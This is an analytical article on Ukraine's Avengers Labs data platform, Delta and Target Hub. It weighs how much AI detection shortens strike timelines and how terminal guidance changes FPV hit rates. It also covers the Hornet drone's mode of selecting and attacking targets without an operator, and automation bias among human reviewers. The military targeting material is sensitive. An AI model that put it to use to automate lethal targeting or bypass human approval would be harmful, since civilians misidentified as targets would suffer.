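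A proper test would use footage that the model had not trained on and whose contents people had verified. It would report recall and precision separately for open ground, camouflage, night and decoys. A UK Ministry of Defence notice, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* (2026), describes a somewhat similar contest, in which companies that want to supply Britain with detection software for drone swarms must show how their models perform on a military task as well as describe them on paper. The notice doesn't mention Avengers or its data.

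### Avengers Labs and the British agreement

Ukraine could run such a test itself, because Avengers Labs already holds the labelled footage. The platform contains 5 million frames, most of them from Delta, showing tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones. *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in March 2026, describes the collection as millions of frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. That works out to about 50 to 500 frames per flight, and frames from one flight can look much alike. The collection therefore has well under 5 million distinct scenes, but still far more than a private company could film and label.

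Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that companies cannot copy these images and instead send their training and validation code to a secure platform, where the training takes place. Validation means checking a model on images kept out of its training, so each company can presumably learn how well its own model performs. These rules protect the footage, which could reveal Ukrainian positions and methods, but they leave outsiders dependent on the ministry for the choice of images and the quality of the labels.

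The Ukrainian government set the terms of access in Resolution No. 310, adopted in March 2026. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) dates the announcement to 12 March. A company must not have owners or managers with Russian ties, do business in Russia, operate in occupied territory, or be under sanctions. By September, more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform and troops were using three products tested on it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform*, which cites the ministry. Some of the models trained on these images steer weapons rather than send alerts to a person.

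Britain became the first foreign partner in the Avengers platform when Prime Minister Andy Burnham and President Zelensky signed an AI agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The agreement promised Britain access to the platform, which British officials call Avengers AI Labs. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* technology describes early projects with three British firms. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors for guarding military bases, and another explores low-power chips for drones. Neither detects vehicles, but a defence source told Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*, that Britain was also considering using the platform for vehicle detection.

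A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to 12 companies to propose projects (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). It particularly wants drones that keep working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails. Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Because of the delay, if Russian crews change their camouflage, examples of the new kind will reach British training runs later than they reach the Ukrainian ministry's annotators.

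## How far automated analysis shortens the path to a strike

Even a perfect detector would speed up only part of the process between a vehicle appearing on video and being hit. Someone has to find the vehicle, confirm what it is and share its position with other units. A commander then assigns a weapon and a crew, and the drone or shell has to reach the target. Avengers helps find the vehicle. It may also speed up confirmation by showing the reviewer where to look, or slow it down if many alerts are false. The shared map and Target Hub handle sharing positions and assigning weapons and crews, and both could do so without AI.

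### What the 20-minute figure measures

A battalion chief of staff in the Khartiia Corps, part of Ukraine's National Guard, gave the clearest timing from a combat unit. The officer told Méheut and Konovalova that it once took at least 20 minutes from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds, and that it now takes three to five. This interval begins after the target has been found, so the saving cannot come from faster detection and must come from sharing, assignment and whatever the gun crews do before they fire. The headline of NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applies the figure to drones, but the officer was describing artillery.

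This is one officer's recollection, with no date for the slower time, and the battalion may have changed its procedures as well as its software. Others describe much larger time savings. Ukraine's 8th Corps, which tested Target Hub over two months of combat, said written target reports sometimes took up to three days to go up the chain of command and come back as a decision. With Target Hub, Delta lists the units able to strike and a commander picks one within minutes, according to Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers "Uber" for strikes* (2026). In a Business Insider interview reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2025), Myronenko also gave 72 hours as the delay before Delta. Three days is presumably the worst case for a stationary target, such as a dugout, because units would not wait that long to attack a moving truck.

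Satellite images used to go through a review in Kyiv that could take hours or days, but some now reach a soldier's device in as little as 15 minutes. The companies and soldiers involved say this has cut the time needed to locate and hit a target by up to 90%, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Shortens Kill Chain by 90 Percent Using Direct-to-Soldier Satellite Images*. Here too, most of the time saved seems to come from skipping a review.

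No map can shorten the time a drone takes to fly to its target. At 60 km/h, a drone needs about three and a half minutes to cover 3.55 km, the Unmanned Systems Forces' average strike distance, and longer if its crew launched from well behind their own lines. Méheut and Konovalova write that anything moving near the front can be spotted and hit within seconds, but a strike that fast is possible only when an armed drone is already overhead.

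Suppose a crew needs 10 minutes to find a howitzer, and its unit needs another 20 to open fire after the crew reports it. If faster sharing and assignment cut those 20 minutes to 4, the whole process takes 14 minutes instead of 30.

| Invented case | Search | Report to fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min |
| Near-instant detection alone | about 0 | 20 min | about 20 min |
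| Faster sharing alone | 10 min | 4 min | 14 min |
| Both | about 0 | 4 min | about 4 min |

In this example, faster sharing saves 16 minutes and automated detection saves 10. Detection matters more once sharing is fast, because the same 10 minutes are a third of a 30-minute path but about 70% of a 14-minute one. The savings also depend on the starting figures: a crew that would take an hour to find a well-hidden gun has far more to gain from automated detection, provided the software can detect the gun at all. If the software misses three howitzers in ten and people need the full 10 minutes to find those, the average search takes 3 minutes and the total with both improvements rises from 4 minutes to 7.

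### More targets or faster strikes

Avengers can also find vehicles in video that nobody is watching. Without the software, no one would have reported those vehicles, so there is no time from detection to strike to compare with. The software could therefore add many targets without making any single strike quicker.

This is why daily totals are poor evidence of speed. Rozouvan reports in *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* that Ukrainian forces were using Delta to destroy more than 2,000 targets a day in August 2025. By the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counted more than 6,600 hits a day. The increase does not mean that a strike took a third of the time, because the later figure counts hits rather than destroyed targets, and over the same year units gained more drones and a stronger incentive to record their results.

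Finding more targets can even lengthen the average wait. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people find 8 targets an hour and strike crews can attack 10. If a detector raises the number found to 14, the crews attack 10 instead of 8, but the queue grows by 4 every hour and targets wait longer. A faster detector would not increase the number of attacks until the commander had more strike crews.

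Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI center, would judge AI by whether it shortens the kill chain and makes strikes more accurate. In June 2026 the center was still working out with the units how to measure this, he told LB.ua in *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026).

### The case for speed

Tsvok nevertheless expects the side that decides faster to have the advantage. Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, told Méheut and Konovalova much the same. *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 CSIS paper by Bondar and Matt Mande, contains her fuller argument. Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. A typical strike with a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers through its camera, needs three to six people: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the explosive and a commander. Both armies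 are short of people, so buying more drones helps only if the same soldiers can direct more of them. Bondar and Mande see software as the only way to do that, and they note that Russia is hurrying to build Svod, its equivalent of Delta.

This is a strong argument for software that coordinates drones, but a weaker one for automatic detection. Much of what Bondar and Mande credit to Delta, such as keeping drones out of each other's way and telling friend from foe, involves no image analysis. In his Modern War Institute article, James Andreasen gives most of the credit to shared records and to local commanders' authority to fire. He values Avengers for taking a first look at video that people would otherwise have to watch for hours. He wants American exercises to measure the time from detection to a correct decision and to count how often someone copies data by hand. If Ukrainian units published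 such figures, outsiders could see how much of the time saved came from automatic detection and how much from other factors.

Russian troops have also adapted. Since 2025 they have attacked mainly by infiltration, usually in groups of one to three infantrymen who use any available cover, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks*. Neither army can mass heavy equipment within 30 km of the front. Fast strikes probably helped cause this, and they have left fewer vehicles there for a detector like Avengers to find.

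Two planning assistants are meant to speed up decisions that now take hours. As of August 2026, commanders had not yet tried SPECTR, Tsvok's chatbot. Marichka, from the armed forces' Central Research Institute, is a pilot project that runs on training data without classified information. Its developers hope to cut the time that brigade and higher headquarters spend on a combat decision from 6 to 12 hours to minutes, according to hromadske's *Ukrainian military unveils its own AI system, Marichka* (2026). Marichka would compare the two sides' forces and model a commander's options, but the commander would still decide. Neither assistant can have contributed to the time savings that units report today.

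### The exercises in Estonia and Germany

The most direct testimony for automatic detection comes from Hedgehog, the 2025 exercise in Estonia. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Crow" told Méheut and Konovalova that vehicles appeared nonstop on Delta, a click away from destruction, and that AI helped to spot them so fast, but he gave no times. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka told CEPA that the allied forces had not expected the speed of decision-making. Both explanations may be right, but nobody repeated the exercise with the alerts switched off to measure how much they contributed.

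The German exercise, Combined Resolve, took place in April and May 2026. About 3,500 American personnel, mostly from an armoured brigade, tried to take a position from a force that included drone crews of the 412th "Nemesis" regiment of the Unmanned Systems Forces. The Americans lost vehicles so quickly that the organisers had to bring them back as fresh units to keep the exercise going, according to *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game*, Euromaidan Press' summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Andreasen's platoon-sized Ukrainian group was reinforcing the training centre's own opposing force, a full-time battalion that knows the ground well.

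The exercise's scoring also helped the Ukrainian drones. A drone only had to hover over a vehicle or come close to it to score a kill, according to *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany*. At the front, most FPV attacks without guidance software miss, so the exercise probably counted many kills that real attacks would not have achieved.

Captain Allan Watson, who led one of the American companies, adds other reasons in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened*. His vehicles entered a 14 by 27 km training area through its only gate, with Ukrainian drones already watching. They lacked the counter-drone equipment he would have wanted. Within hours his soldiers had spread out, hidden their vehicles among trees and switched from roads to steep gullies. The opposing force still found them, but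 Watson says it needed scouts on the ground. Halfway through, the Ukrainians changed sides and fought alongside the Americans.

Watson has his company's reputation to defend, but he says the Ukrainians gave a masterclass in getting quickly from sighting to strike. Both exercises are good evidence that experienced drone crews with a shared map can overwhelm a force that isn't used to them. To find out how much Delta itself contributed, the organisers would have to give it to American crews or take it away from the Ukrainians.

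### Guidance for the last few hundred metres

The Khartiia officer's figure leaves out time lost to misses, which terminal guidance could reduce. This software keeps a drone on a chosen target during the last part of its flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025, found that it raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews could then use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, which summarises the findings. CSIS based them on interviews with soldiers and with manufacturers, who have products to sell.

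At a 15% hit rate, a crew needs an average of about seven drones (1 ÷ 0.15) to score a hit, compared with 1.3 at 75%. If the crew sent one drone every five minutes, the higher hit rate would cut the average time to a hit from 33 minutes to about 7. That would save more time than either improvement in the howitzer example, although crews can lose less time to each miss by launching several drones at once.

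Three months after the CSIS figures, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) was much less hopeful, finding that neither army was using AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". The drones had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Many units were turning to drones on fibre-optic cables, which jamming cannot cut off. These doubts concern the software on the drones, and the same paper describes Delta and its store of data as a possible advantage for Ukraine.

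By June 2026 some of this had changed, and Tsvok was calling terminal guidance one of the most prominent uses of AI on the market. The Hornet, a medium-range attack drone from the American company Perennial Autonomy, can lock on to a target from 300 to 500 metres, according to The Insider's *General AI*, and Ukrainian crews have used it against the roads that link Russia to Crimea. But the Hornet is weak evidence that guidance works on cheap quadcopters at the front, because it costs at least $10,000 and the manufacturer quoted in 2025 had already said that guidance usually worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances.

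In August 2026 Andreasen reported that experienced Ukrainian pilots often flew the final attack by hand, without the guidance software, because they hit more often that way. They can change the aim point, cope with a half-hidden target and notice when the software has locked on to the wrong object. They use the software mainly when the radio link begins to fail. This is consistent with the CSIS figures if most of the improvement comes in attacks where the link is jammed or the pilot is less practised.

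### Drones that choose their own targets

With terminal guidance, a person has already picked the target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes another use for models trained on Avengers Labs, in which a drone enters an assigned area, detects a target on its own and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not say whether a person would approve the attack. Andreasen calls systems that search, select and attack by themselves uncommon. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true autonomy of this kind, although Russia has come closest with its V2U drone.

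The Hornet makes that harder to maintain. In normal use it proposes targets and the operator confirms one. According to The Insider, if it loses contact with its base, it selects a target and attacks without the operator. The Insider doesn't say how often this happens. The mode appears to meet the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon, one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator who has lost contact with the drone also can't override it, which weakens The Decoder's claim, taken from CSIS, that Ukrainian operators can override such functions at any time.

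Ukraine's stated principle is that a person must approve a strike. Tsvok told LB.ua that a person should decide whether to act on AI's recommendations, but that a gun turret could fire by itself if the enemy was coming from a known direction and no friendly troops were in the area. He said the risks would have to be managed where civilians might be present.

In June 2026 he went further, telling Reuters, in the agency's paraphrase, that AI systems could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026) quotes him asking, "how do we keep up with making decisions that autonomous systems propose?", but he did not say that Ukraine should remove people from those decisions.

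For ground targets, removing the human reviewer would save little time at present. In the four-minute example above, a 20-second check of an alert would take up a twelfth of the time. Delay matters more in air defence, because an attack drone flying at 180 km/h covers a kilometre in 20 seconds. The pressure to drop human approval is likely to be strongest in air defence, where the targets are usually unmanned.

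### Whether the reviewer really checks

A person who approves every strike may still not be checking much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that short decision times turn supervision into routine approval, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without question. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, include Ukraine among the places where they believe armies formally keep a human in the loop while incentives and opaque software undermine the check. In Ukraine, the incentive is to approve alerts, since units earn points for confirmed hits and a reviewer earns none for rejecting an alert.

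Civilians would suffer much of the harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilians will be less protected if armies treat a probability score as a legal judgment. A detector can correctly label a van as a vehicle without determining whether it carries ammunition or a family leaving a village. The Hornet scans for signs such as the Russian military's black number plates and painted Z markings, but civilians also drive on the roads where it searches for targets.

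Some evidence suggests that military personnel don't blindly trust targeting software. *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage, but features that explained the advice reduced the distrust. The sample is large and relevant, though soldiers in an experiment may be more careful than tired analysts on duty. Distrust can also do harm if the software correctly identifies a target as civilian. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for research into what leads people to trust or distrust these systems, and sees a deeper danger in the speed and scale at which the systems produce targets. Its argument for that danger is theoretical and not based on experiments.

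Supporters reply that people make mistakes too, particularly after hours in front of thirty screens. Software doesn't get tired, and CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* lists a lighter mental load among the benefits its supporters claim. Andreasen also says the software reduces crews' workload. This argument is convincing for missed vehicles, which a tired person is likely to overlook, but less so for wrong identifications. The time saved on searching helps prevent those only if reviewers spend some of it on checking. If commanders use that time to send reviewers more alerts, each alert may get less attention than before.

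Bondar said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that recognition software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, and the people who saw the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. Nobody has published how many errors human reviewers miss. The ministry could measure this by mixing old clips of known civilian vehicles into the alerts and counting how many the reviewers reject at the start and end of a shift.
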